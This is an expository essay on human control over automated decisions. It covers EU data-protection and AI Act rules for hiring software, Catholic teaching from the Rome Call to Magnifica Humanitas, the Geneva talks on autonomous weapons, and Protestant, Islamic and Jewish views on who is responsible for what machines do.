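The recruiter's care with the shortlist does not help the 1,800 rejected applicants under Article 22, because no person took part in rejecting them. The GDPR's preamble gives recruitment without human intervention as an example of what the article covers. The chain might argue that automation was necessary for entering into a contract. The European regulators' guidelines accept this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications, but it is harder to make for 2,000. The SCHUFA ruling might also apply to the software company if it calculates scores on its own account rather than processing data for the chain.

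The chain could ask its recruiter to confirm each rejection. At ten seconds each, this would take her five hours. At three minutes each, long enough to read a short CV, it would take 90 hours. The ten-second check looks much like the clerk's job and would probably fail the test, while the three-minute check would lose much of the saving the chain bought the software for. Matthias's cancer software raised the same difficulty.

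In Britain, the chain could leave the 1,800 rejections to the software if it offered the safeguards and complied with the rule on sensitive data. A rejected applicant could then ask for a person to reconsider her case. If few applicants asked, these reviews would take far less than 90 hours. But applicants can use this right only if they know about it. According to Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*, many organisations use AI hiring tools without recognising that these trigger data protection duties.

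The AI Act does not require anyone to read the 1,800 applications. The chain could assign a trained recruiter to monitor the tool, watch for patterns in its rejections and restore applicants when she found a mistake. This might satisfy Articles 14 and 26, but the chain could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Act does not displace. Conversely, if the recruiter read every CV, Article 22 would not apply, but a provider that had hidden the tool's limitations from her would still breach Article 14 of the AI Act.

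### The postponed timetable

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools were due to apply in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Providers that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards will strongly influence what "effectively overseen" means in practice. The European standards bodies missed a 2025 deadline and were still drafting when the Commission proposed the postponement that November. The Commission then missed its own February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

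Article 22 may change too. A separate Commission proposal, also from November 2025, would reword it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. An organisation could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This would help the supermarket chain, whose difficulty is that it could pay a recruiter to read 2,000 applications. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so disputes over the clerk's click would continue. The proposal was not part of the law that postponed the AI Act's duties.

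### Possible oversight and successful oversight

Critics of the AI Act object that it requires only that oversight be possible, not that it succeed. Laux and Ruschemeier's analysis supports this objection for automation bias, since the provider must enable recruiters to be aware of the bias but need not show that they resist it. The same is true of the other items in Article 14. For example, a provider can supply an override button that no recruiter ever uses. One expert quoted in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about a system once they hear that someone is watching it.

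Defenders can reply that Article 14 is only one safeguard. The Act has separate requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management, and it treats oversight as particularly important for risks that remain despite them. A provider also cannot guarantee what a tired recruiter at another organisation will do, and it would be unfair to hold the provider liable whenever she missed an error. For many hiring decisions, there is no agreed right answer against which to judge her.

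This is a good argument against requiring perfect oversight, but a weaker one against requiring evidence that oversight works. The chain and the provider could plant twenty strong applications that the tool had wrongly scored low, and count how many the recruiters picked out. They would only need to choose errors that any competent recruiter should recognise, without settling who deserved each job.

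The Act may already support this approach. Under Article 9, testing must ensure that a high-risk system complies with the Act's design requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. A strict reading would require a provider to test its tool with recruiters as well as with data, while a lenient one would require only a check that the override button works. The text does not settle which reading is correct or specify how many of the twenty applicants the recruiters would have to rescue.

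## The Catholic Church from the Rome Call to Magnifica Humanitas

The Catholic Church asks whether people may leave some decisions to a machine at all, even one that rarely makes mistakes. This question comes before the one European law addresses, which is whether a person really took part in a decision. Between 2020 and 2026, the Church's answer grew from a short pledge, signed with technology companies, into an encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church. The main documents differ a good deal in authority.

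| Document | Who issued it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Rome Call for AI Ethics (February 2020) | A Vatican academy, with companies and public bodies | A voluntary pledge, not Church teaching |
| Address to the G7 (June 2024) | Pope Francis | Papal teaching in one of its less formal forms |
| *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025) | Two Vatican departments, with Francis's approval | Official teaching, ranking below a pope's own encyclicals |
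| *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) | Pope Leo XIV | One of the weightiest forms of ordinary papal teaching |
| Papers for the Geneva weapons talks | The Holy See, the Church's central government | The position of a party to the weapons convention |

None of these documents binds a government, but Catholics owe an encyclical a serious assent that they do not owe a diplomatic paper. Popes rarely use encyclicals to define doctrine infallibly, though, and Catholics have more room to disagree with a pope's judgements about policy, such as which weapons to ban, than with his moral principles.

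### From responsible designers to human control

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which studies bioethics, signed the Rome Call with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. Leaders of other religions signed it later. The Rome Call has six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Under these principles, AI systems should be explainable, people should know when they are dealing with a machine, and those who design and deploy AI should act responsibly.

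None of the six principles explicitly requires that a person be able to override a system. The benefits office could largely meet them by explaining how its software scores claims and correcting any bias, while still letting the software refuse claims without human review.

Francis explicitly demanded human control over AI when he addressed the leaders of the G7 on 14 June 2024. He distinguished choosing, which a machine can do by applying fixed criteria or statistical inference, from deciding, which requires a practical evaluation that he thought only people could make. His example was software that helps judges decide whether to let prisoners serve their sentences at home. The software predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, and may use data such as the prisoner's education or credit rating. Francis feared that it would in effect determine the prisoner's future, although people can change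 in ways that such data do not predict.

Human judges also rely on categories, so the prisoner's capacity to change does not by itself show that a judge would do better than the score. But a judge can meet him, hear what has changed since his conviction and take it into account. This is an advantage only if she does so before she reads the score, or is at least willing to depart from it.

Francis concluded that people must safeguard "a space for proper human control" over the choices AI programs make, and that human dignity depends on it. The Holy See quoted the line later that year in a statement on autonomous weapons. Francis did not explain what made control "proper". He was more definite about weapons, telling the G7 that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Campaigners against autonomous weapons still quote that sentence.

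The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) gave these demands a theoretical basis. It treats intelligence as an essential part of how God created humans in his image and holds that AI imitates some products of human intelligence without possessing it. The doctrinal department usually issues notes to correct errors or reaffirm contested truths, but *AI and the Vatican* explains that this one had a different purpose. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist in Vienna, describes it as a summary of earlier Vatican statements that also presents an overall account (Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*).

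On control, the note does specify that people who use AI to make a decision keep ultimate responsibility for it, and that someone must be accountable at each stage. Doctors, for example, may use AI to help with a diagnosis but must not delegate treatment decisions to it. The Vatican also asked people to evaluate each application of AI in its own context, and every level of society to respond to AI's effects according to the principle of subsidiarity. This principle, to which Leo would later give a larger role, holds that decisions belong with the smallest community able to make them.

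### Why Leo thinks a machine cannot judge

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026 and published it on 25 May. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII had responded to the conditions of industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The day after he signed it, Leo XIV set up a commission on AI that brought together seven Vatican institutions (Spadaro, *Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026).

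The Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) also deals with truth, work and freedom, but Leo's case for human control depends above all on what he thinks machines lack. In paragraph 99 he denies that they have experiences, a point he repeated to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October. He told them that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships, and cannot know "from within" what friendship or responsibility is (Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*).

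Leo applies this to war in paragraph 198, writing, "No algorithm can make war morally acceptable." The American bishops' guide to the subject, the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), opens with this passage. The Holy See later explained the reasoning more fully in a paper for the Geneva talks, which said that machines can only calculate, whereas moral judgement "involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people" (Payne, in *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*).

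Suppose an officer has to decide whether to shell a farmhouse that shelters both enemy soldiers and a family. Software may be better than she is at calculating how many people will die, but she must then judge whether the military gain could justify those deaths. In Leo's view, this requires her to understand what a child's death means and to accept that she will have to answer for it. Software might correctly recommend holding fire without making that judgment.

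In paragraph 99, Leo also says that AI systems feel nothing, whereas the intergovernmental charters left open whether they could suffer. His separate reason for denying them rights or personhood is that granting either could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". This reason would keep some force even if AI systems could feel pain, because a claimant would still need someone who can correct a wrongful refusal, but it would not justify hurting a machine that could suffer.

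### Responsibility, alignment and subsidiarity

In paragraph 105, Leo asks for responsibility to be "clearly defined at every stage", from a system's designers and developers to the people who rely on it for particular decisions, as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026). This covers more people than the Delft philosophers' tracing condition, which one person with the right understanding can satisfy. After the Tempe crash, only the car's operator was convicted. Leo's rule would also have required Uber to establish in advance who was responsible for switching off the car's emergency braking and who for the risk that operators would stop watching the road.

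An organisation could still define responsibility clearly but assign it badly, for example by making the clerk with her four seconds answerable for the last stage. The demand in paragraph 105 therefore needs to be paired with a demand that the people held responsible have enough control to deserve it.

Leo also thinks that oversight can come too late, because a system's design may already be unjust. In paragraph 104 he writes that if developers build a system to treat some people's lives as worth less than others', its criteria already "contradict the inalienable dignity of the human person", a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Can the Pope's Magnifica Humanitas Rally Support for Technology Governance?*. If the benefits office told its developers to give less weight to claims from people with criminal records, a clerk who carefully checked that the software had applied this rule correctly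 would only make the discrimination more reliable.

This also explains his doubt about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values or intentions people want them to have. In paragraph 107 he questions whether alignment is enough if a few people choose the values. A company could train an assistant to follow the company's values faithfully, and test it thoroughly, without consulting the millions of people who will use it. In terms of the tracking condition, the assistant would respond well to human reasons, but those reasons would be the company's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open whose reasons should count, but Leo at least says that the builders' preferences cannot settle the question.

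He proposes participation instead, calling in paragraph 108 for "clear criteria and effective oversight, grounded in participation and subsidiarity", especially when AI affects public goods and fundamental rights. In paragraph 109 he adds that communities need more than a chance to oversee a system after others have set its standards.

For the benefits office, tenants would need a say before the council bought the software, for example over whether a missing payslip should lead to a refusal or a telephone call. That would put them at least partly in command of the software. A tenants' panel that reviewed a sample of refusals each year would not be enough.

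Subsidiarity gives a decision to a smaller group only if that group is able to take it. A parish or town cannot stop an arms race or test a large language model on its own, so Leo's appeal for international bodies is consistent with his appeal for local participation. In his October speech, he called creating institutions to put ethical principles into practice the "most urgent" need, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026), and asked for shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm.

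It is harder to know what to do when a community makes an unjust choice. The town's residents might vote to refuse every doubtful claim from newcomers. Leo could reply that paragraph 104 already excludes this, because dignity limits what a majority may choose. But most disagreements are less clear. Residents may reasonably differ over how much evidence of income to require, and subsidiarity only determines who should discuss the question.

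### Effective, self-aware and responsible

Leo's strictest demand, in paragraph 200, concerns war: nobody may hand the decision to use lethal force over to "opaque or automated processes", and people must keep it under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control". Francis used the single adjective "proper" and campaigners use "meaningful", whereas Leo uses three adjectives that people can apply separately.

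Control is "effective" only if it can change what happens. An officer does not have effective control if the screen shows a strike already under way, or if there is a cancel button but only two seconds to use it. An officer with plenty of time probably lacks it too if superiors punish anyone who refuses a recommended strike.

"Self-aware" is the oddest of the three in English, since nobody had suggested that officers lacked self-awareness. RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, a Spanish report on the Holy See's November paper, uses "consciente", which can simply mean aware of what one is doing. Leo used "informed" in the same place in his October speech. If "self-aware" only meant conscious, it would exclude one computer supervising another but allow a tired officer to approve targets by reflex. The wider meaning, aware of what one is doing, also excludes that officer and a commander who does not know that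 his weapon mistakes tractors for radar vehicles.

"Responsible" rules out an arrangement in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the death. An example would be a commander who did everything expected of him, but whose weapon learned after launch to attack something he could not have foreseen. Matthias would call this a responsibility gap, and for Leo it would be a reason not to use the weapon. "Responsible" might also describe how a person exercises control, in which case it excludes recklessness. A commander who knows exactly what his weapon will do to a village and does not care has effective and informed control but, on this reading, not responsible control. The phrase therefore requires more than the Delft account, which allows that a war criminal can have meaningful human control over his weapon.

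The word "opaque" extends the demand beyond autonomous weapons. An analyst might receive a name from a targeting program, be unable to find out why the program chose it, and order a strike. She has formally made the decision, and if the weapon used has no autonomy, the Geneva text would not cover the strike. Under Leo's wording, she may still have delegated the decision to an opaque process.

Leo's demand forbids the loitering munition only if the decision that counts is the munition's dive rather than the commander's launch. The result under Article 36's criteria depended on the same question. Counting the dive fits better with Leo's call to ban lethal autonomous weapons, since many of them would already comply if only the launch counted.

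### Jobs, credit and freedom

Leo asks for less when AI affects someone's job or access to credit than when it involves lethal force. In paragraphs 102 to 105, he asks that the criteria respect people's dignity and that someone be responsible at each stage, but he does not reserve these decisions for human control. The GDPR is stricter in this respect, because it limits when a bank may leave a refusal entirely to software.

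The difference needs to be justified, because the argument about judgement seems to apply in both cases. Whether to lend to a woman who missed payments while her son was ill is partly a moral question, and a machine that does not know illness or friendship "from within" is no better able to judge her than to judge a soldier. If that inability were enough to exclude a machine from the decision about the soldier, it would be hard to see why a bank may use one to decide on the loan.

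The best reason for a stricter rule on life-and-death decisions is that death is irreversible. RIIAL reports that the Holy See gives this as a reason not to entrust such decisions to artificial systems. The woman refused credit can appeal or apply to another bank, so a person can still judge her case later. That justifies a weaker rule for credit as long as the appeal is real. The argument is weaker for a family who lose their home while waiting for an appeal, and many decisions about housing or medical care are closer to their case than to hers.

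Leo's October speech moved the boundary by saying that decisions affecting "human life, freedom, and the use of force" must always remain under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" (Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). His examples included entering someone in a border-control database and putting someone on a target list, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. The strict rule would now clearly cover Francis's prisoner, but presumably not a loan applicant, unless "freedom" includes the freedom that money brings.

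The speech is also looser than the encyclical in asking for human "oversight" of these decisions rather than "control", even though Leo said in it that people must never delegate them. If a border agency let software put travellers on a watch list and had an officer monitor the results, there would be oversight, but the agency would still have delegated the decisions. An encyclical carries more authority than a speech, so "control" is the safer guide to what Leo requires when someone's life is at stake.

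### Which steps need belief in God

The argument about killing can be set out in five steps:

1. Every human being has a dignity that others must respect.
2. Respecting it requires anyone who decides to kill a person to make a moral judgement about doing so.
3. Moral judgement requires conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of others as people.
4. Machines have none of these.
5. Therefore, people must not leave a decision to kill to a machine.

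Catholic teaching bases the first step on the belief that God made humans in his image. In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, the philosopher Edward Harcourt welcomes the encyclical but objects to this foundation, arguing that the uniqueness of the human "doesn’t need a theological foundation". A Catholic could reply that dignity is more secure if it comes from God, because a government that grants it by treaty can withdraw from the treaty. This reply concerns how firmly dignity is grounded, so even if it is right, an atheist who accepts human dignity on other grounds can still go on to the second step.

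The second step has secular defenders too. ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) objects that such a system, when aimed at people, ends their lives without anyone realising the weight of the decision. Human Rights Watch likewise welcomed Leo's intervention because it supported a treaty, without adopting his theology.

A secular reader who cares only about results is more likely to reject the second step. Suppose that autonomous munitions killed two civilians in every hundred strikes and munitions with a human operator killed five. Someone who insisted on the operator would have to explain to the families of the three additional victims why a moral judgement mattered more than the victims' lives. The Holy See answers that obeying humanitarian law is indispensable but not sufficient, because we must first ask whether anyone may delegate lethal force at all. This answer identifies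 the disagreement but does not resolve it. Defenders of human control can also question whether anyone has reliable figures like these for real combat.

The third and fourth steps do not require belief in God either. Many atheists doubt that current AI systems are conscious, and some would agree that a being with no experience cannot understand what it means to kill. Functionalists, who think that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of, could reply that a machine which recognised moral reasons and responded to them well enough would be judging. The fourth step is also easier to defend for the systems of 2026 than for every possible machine. But a responsible person would still have to answer for the deaths, so Leo's case for control would not depend entirely on the fourth step.

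Parts of the encyclical may have seemed unoriginal to some readers because so little of its argument requires faith. The Immanent Frame, a forum on religion and public life, observed that its sections on participation, oversight and the values built into technology "sound familiar" to anyone who follows debates about AI ethics, whatever their politics. This is a fair comment on those sections, but their familiarity also suggests that secular regulators could use them with little adaptation.

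### Whether the premise supports the conclusion

Even if machines cannot judge, people may sometimes use them to kill without leaving any judgement to them. An artillery shell has no conscience, but nobody says that a gunner has delegated her decision to it, because she judged the target before she fired. The commander of the loitering munition could claim the same, since he decided that radar vehicles in the valley were lawful targets and that destroying them was worth the risk.

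His claim holds only for the circumstances he considered, and those did not include a family taking shelter beside a radar vehicle after the launch. A shell raises the same problem, but only for the few seconds of its flight, whereas the munition may search for hours. The premise about machines therefore supports limiting where, for how long and against what people may use autonomous weapons, so that an earlier human judgement covers whatever happens.

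It does not on its own support a complete ban. To support one, Leo also needs to claim, for instance, that war changes too quickly for any earlier judgement to hold, or that someone must judge each victim individually at the time. The first claim is empirical, and is probably true of a battle in a town but not of a missile over an empty sea. The second is a moral claim that would condemn much ordinary artillery fire, since gunners often cannot see the people they kill.

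The premise better supports another of Leo's demands. If someone must make a moral judgement, an officer who approves a target without thinking does not meet that requirement. Placing a human in the process is then pointless unless she has the time and knowledge to judge, as the words "effective" and "self-aware" require.

### The paper of 19 November 2026

The Holy See has asked for human control over weapons since at least 2021, when its ambassador in Geneva sought to preserve "meaningful human control over weapon systems", according to Catholic World Report's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots*. By September 2023 it was also asking for a binding agreement, and for a moratorium on autonomous weapons until states had concluded one (The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules for lethal* (2023)). It repeated this call in August 2024, when Archbishop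 Balestrero complained that battlefields were "becoming testing grounds" for such weapons (Vatican News (2024)), and in February 2026 (Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026)).

Its paper for the Seventh Review Conference, dated a day before the conference closed, turns the encyclical's phrase into conditions that a military could try to meet. RIIAL reports the main ones. Whoever authorises force must take account of the context, the system's limits and the foreseeable consequences. Screens and procedures must give that person a real opportunity to question a recommendation and refuse. If the pace of operations makes this impossible, nominal supervision does not count as control. Those who design, train, authorise and use the system must all answer for it, document their roles and keep logs.

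An investigator could use the logs to check some of this, such as whether an officer had four minutes to consider a strike, opened the video and had refused two other strikes that week. But the investigator could not tell from them whether she recognised the people in the video as people, which the Holy See considers part of moral judgement. An army could therefore prove that it had met the conditions for judgement more easily than that anyone had exercised it.

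The Holy See's condition that the means of control keep working even when communications deteriorate is particularly demanding for the loitering munition. The December draft, by contrast, would have accepted a munition with no radio link. Under the Holy See's condition, a munition would presumably have to break off its attack as soon as it lost contact with its operator. An enemy could then defeat it by jamming the signal, a weakness that Sparrow expected to push armies towards full autonomy.

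The paper also proposes a permanent ban on systems that select human beings as targets or can be expected to cause accidental casualties. The first part resembles the ICRC's proposal. The second appears to go beyond existing law, which permits an attack that will foreseeably harm civilians if the harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the paper's ban, a munition that hunts radar vehicles might be allowed in a desert but would be banned near farms.

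The Holy See wants states to suspend the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons until they agree on binding rules. During the talks, a moratorium would stop armies from acquiring weapons they would then be reluctant to give up. But governments would need to agree on which weapons it covered. Compliance would also be difficult to verify, because an army could change the software of a munition that needs an operator's approval so that it no longer does. The conference instead gave its experts two more years to develop an instrument.

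## Protestant, Muslim, Jewish, Buddhist and interfaith statements

Few religions have a leader who can speak for all their members, as the pope does for Catholics. Some Protestant statements on AI have about seventy signers, and others come from a world council of churches. Muslim and Jewish jurists give rulings that other jurists may reject, and the leading Buddhist account comes from one philosopher. Most of these writers agree with the Vatican that people remain responsible for what machines do, but their reasons differ, and some would permit weapons that Leo XIV would ban.

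### Stewards who must give an account

On 11 April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released an evangelical statement of principles on AI (Strode, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern*, 2019). Christianity Today (2019) counted about 65 initial endorsers, including the convention's president and several well-known theologians. They spoke for themselves, since evangelicals have no common authority. S. Joshua Swamidass, an AI scientist and evangelical, was glad that religious leaders had taken up the subject but found the document disappointing (WashU, *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence*, 2019).

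The full text is in ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a later guide for churches. The signers start from the belief that God made every human being in his image and entrusted the stewardship of creation to humans alone. A steward looks after something that belongs to someone else and must account for it to the owner. The signers conclude that people cannot hand their moral accountability to "any form of AI that will ever be created", and that God will judge people for their own actions and for those of the tools they make.

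The stewardship argument differs from Leo's, which depends on machines having no conscience. The evangelical signers also deny that technology can be a moral agent, but their stewardship argument does not need that claim. If the owner of an estate appoints a steward, being better at managing land does not make a visitor the steward. By the same reasoning, a machine that judged claims better than any official would still not hold the office that God gave to humans.

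In June 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, adopted the resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*. The resolution anticipates that machines will surpass people at some tasks. It rejects any view of humanity that rests only on human abilities, and holds that people alone bear moral responsibility for developing and using AI. No advance in AI could refute this position, but it offers nothing to a reader who does not believe in God.

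The resolution is not binding, sets no rule for oversight and does not mention war. A former head of the ERLC, writing in The Christian Post's *So. Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023), describes such resolutions as a serious indicator of what Southern Baptists agree on at the time.

Stewardship supports less human control than it may seem to. A steward can hire labourers and let them decide when to cut the hay, as long as he answers for the harvest. The director of the benefits office could likewise let software decide claims if she accepted responsibility for every refusal. The 2019 signers ask for "continual human oversight and discretion" to find and reduce bias, but someone could provide that by reviewing only a sample of refusals.

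### What the 2019 statement allows in war

Article 10 of the evangelical statement applies love of neighbour and the principles of just war to military AI. The just war tradition permits some wars but limits how people may fight them. The signers think AI might reduce deaths and protect civilians. They require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. They want legitimate authorities to review military AI continually, and hold human agents fully responsible for whatever a system does.

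The words "substantially enabled" make this statement broader than the Geneva drafts, because they cover an ordinary bomb dropped on a target that software proposed. The words "or review" make it weaker than it first appears. The commander of the loitering munition could check its settings, launch it, and meet the review condition by studying the recording the next morning, after the strike had killed the family beside the radar vehicle. The signers may have meant a review before anyone dies, but they did not write that. The encyclical's wording, which Human Rights Watch quotes, leaves less room for review after the strike because it puts the decision to use lethal force under human control.

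Full responsibility "for any actions taken by the system" is also open to Sparrow's objection that an officer may be blamed for choices she did not control. An evangelical could reply that the clause concerns God's judgement, and that God would not unjustly condemn an innocent commander because he knows exactly what each person could have foreseen. But a military court lacks that knowledge, and the statement gives it no test for deciding when a commander had enough control to be guilty.

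### The World Council of Churches

The World Council of Churches (WCC) is stricter about weapons. It brings together 356 churches with more than 580 million members, according to its *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence* (2026). Most member churches are Protestant or Orthodox, and neither the Catholic Church nor the Southern Baptist Convention belongs. The council can speak for its members but cannot dictate what they teach.

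Jerry Pillay, general secretary of the World Council of Churches, defined meaningful human control in a June 2026 speech in Mauritius, *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026). Under his definition, people must be able to interrupt an autonomous system at any stage, and operators must "fully comprehend" its capabilities, limits and possible consequences. People must also remain accountable for the harm it does.

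Read strictly, the first two requirements would exclude most autonomous weapons. A munition without a radio link fails the first. The second may be impossible to meet for any weapon that relies on a neural network, and it is stricter than the AI Act's rule for overseers. Pillay may not object to this, because the WCC campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

The organisers also asked Pillay who should be accountable for harm: the programmer, the commander, the government or the machine. He ruled out the machine because it cannot suffer punishment or reflect on what it did, but he kept the other three and added manufacturers and operators. If the munition hit a tractor, each of them could still blame another. He asked for legal frameworks to assign responsibility but did not propose how they should divide it.

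About a week earlier, the WCC had joined more than 200 organisations and individuals in an appeal against AI in warfare (Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*). Peter Prove, who directs the council's work on international affairs, linked the signature to the council's long-standing call for a ban on "killer robots" (Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*). In the appeal, the signatories go much further and ask states to stop using AI tools in targeting, including those that only recommend targets to a person (Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, 2026). They reject a "human in the loop" as a remedy and say that meaningful human control of these systems is not possible at present.

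Pillay's speech and the appeal are consistent if no current system lets anyone fulfil his three roles. That is an empirical claim and could become false. An analyst might one day have an hour to examine each recommendation, good information about the software's errors, and the authority to refuse. Under Pillay's definition, she could then apparently use the software, but the appeal would at least need rewriting.

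The WCC and the evangelical signers both begin from God-given human dignity, so theology alone does not explain their disagreement about war. They also disagree about the facts. The 2019 signers hoped AI would spare civilians, whereas the 2026 signatories thought its use in Gaza and Iran had made war more violent. The WCC is also more suspicious of the companies involved. Its moderator, Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, described data corporations as monopolistic and called responsibility an indispensable part of people's relationship to God (World Council of Churches). A communiqué from an ecumenical meeting on economic justice went further in 2025, linking the present use of AI to the "death-dealing logic of Empire" (World Council of Churches' *Faith communities issue urgent call to transform AI from profit to life* (2025)).

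Bedford-Strohm also said that Leo XIV speaks for all Christians on these issues, according to e-cirkev.cz's *Moderator’s Address* (2026). This is doubtful in the case of autonomous weapons, since Article 10 regulates military AI without banning any kind of weapon.

### Trust and liability in Islam

Muslim writers on responsibility often start from two verses of the Qur'an. In one (33:72), God offers a trust, *amana*, to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it, and humanity accepts. In the other (2:30), God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on earth. Many modern writers take this word to mean a deputy or steward, though some classical commentators took it to mean a successor. Under the related idea of *khilafa*, or trusteeship, people may use what God has given them but must answer for how they use it. A well-known saying of Muhammad compares everyone to a shepherd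 who is responsible for a flock.

On this view, an official who lets software process housing claims is still answerable to God for the claimants. The idea is close to evangelical stewardship and has the same limit, because it establishes who is accountable but not how closely that person must supervise the software.

Islamic law has more detailed rules on liability for damage. Under the Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, if someone digs a well in a public road without permission and another person throws an animal into it, the person who threw it must pay because his act caused the loss directly. An animal's owner generally owes nothing for damage it does of its own accord, but he must pay if he saw it eating a neighbour's crops and did not stop it.

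These rules were written for wells and livestock, so how they apply to AI depends on which analogy a jurist chooses. If software is like a tool, whoever uses it has caused the damage. If a learning system is more like an animal, the victim would bear the loss for some harms, much as Matthias thought nobody was responsible when the Mars vehicle fell into a hole. Even then, an official who saw the software refusing valid claims and let it continue would be liable, so she would have a reason to stop errors she notices but little reason to look for them.

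The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists within the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, has not chosen between these analogies. Its council discussed AI in Doha in May 2025. Governments and Islamic banks take the academy's rulings seriously, but other jurists can disagree with them. Under International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions:

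- its purpose, use, funding and outcomes must be lawful;
- it must bring benefit and prevent harm;
- it must not insult religions or religious symbols;
- it must protect information, rights and freedoms;
- it must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation;
- its use must be honest, transparent and properly documented.

None of these six conditions requires human control, such as having a person approve a machine's decisions, and the resolution does not mention trusteeship. The benefits office might satisfy all six without employing a clerk, if its software refused claims accurately and explained its reasons. The jurists may have taken human accountability before God for granted.

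The academy also recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality, which UNESCO and Leo XIV have both said it cannot. The idea has a parallel in Islamic law, where many modern jurists hold that a charitable endowment can own property and owe debts. An AI system with its own fund could compensate a family it had wrongly made homeless. It still could not take over the trust that God has given a person, because only God can offer that trust.

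Muslim governments have used language closer to that of the other charters. The *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026) is a joint text by ICESCO, an intergovernmental organisation for education, science and culture, and SDAIA, the Saudi data authority. They launched it in September 2024, and 53 member states approved it the following March. Its principles include "accountability and responsibility" and "humanity" (ICESCO (2025)). The charter's sponsors report that participants at the Doha session praised it as a moral and strategic compass, but the academy's resolution records only that the council had reviewed it.

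Scholars have tried to connect AI principles more closely to Islamic ethics. *Islamic virtue-based ethics for artificial intelligence* (2022), by Amana Raquib and colleagues, proposes judging AI by the virtues it encourages and by the higher objectives of Islamic law. A virtue approach would fault a clerk who confirms each of an AI system's refusals in four seconds, even if every refusal were correct, because the routine makes her careless with people in her charge.

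### Agents, courtyards and fire in Jewish law

Jewish law has no central authority either, but its scholars have long debated whether responsibility can pass to someone or something else. A person can appoint an agent to sell a field or even to betroth a wife, and the act counts as that person's own. The rabbis of the Talmud, the central work of rabbinic law, made an exception for wrongdoing. If one man sends another to steal, the thief generally bears the liability, because he should have obeyed God and not the man who sent him (Kiddushin 42b).

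This rule assumes an agent who could have refused. Another passage (Bava Metzia 10b) considers a courtyard, which can acquire goods for its owner much as an agent would. A man who uses his courtyard to steal, such as by shutting the gate on a neighbour's sheep, is responsible for the theft himself. Ravina explains that responsibility stays with an agent only if he is bound by the law he breaks, while Rav Sama holds that it stays with him only if he can choose whether to act.

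A courtyard has no duties and makes no choices, so both explanations leave its owner liable. The same is true of simple software that refuses every claim below a certain score. The explanations could lead to different results for a more advanced machine that could really choose whether to carry out an order but had no duties under the law. The person who sent it would still be liable under Ravina's explanation, but might not be under Rav Sama's, because the machine could have refused. Ravina's explanation is therefore the better one for anyone who wants people to remain responsible however advanced machines become.

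The rabbis also considered people who were not legally competent. Under the Mishnah, the older code on which the Talmud comments, someone who sends a fire with a child is exempt in a human court but liable "by the laws of Heaven" (Bava Kamma 6:4). One view in the Talmud limits the exemption to a man who hands over a glowing coal, which the child then fans into flame. On this view, a man who hands over a flame must pay, because damage is practically certain. Another view exempts him even then, unless he also supplies the wood.

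This distinction helps with cases like the benefits office. A company that sells software it knows will ignore payslips is like someone who hands over a flame. A company whose software develops the fault later, while learning from the office's own decisions, is closer to the man with the coal. Under the Mishnah's rule, the second company might escape a lawsuit and still have done wrong. Matthias asks whether anyone is responsible, whereas the rabbis allow for someone who is responsible in a way no court can enforce.

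Rabbis have begun to apply this tradition to machines. Daniel Nevins did so in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), an opinion for Conservative Judaism's law committee. The committee's opinions guide Conservative rabbis but have no authority over Orthodox Jews.

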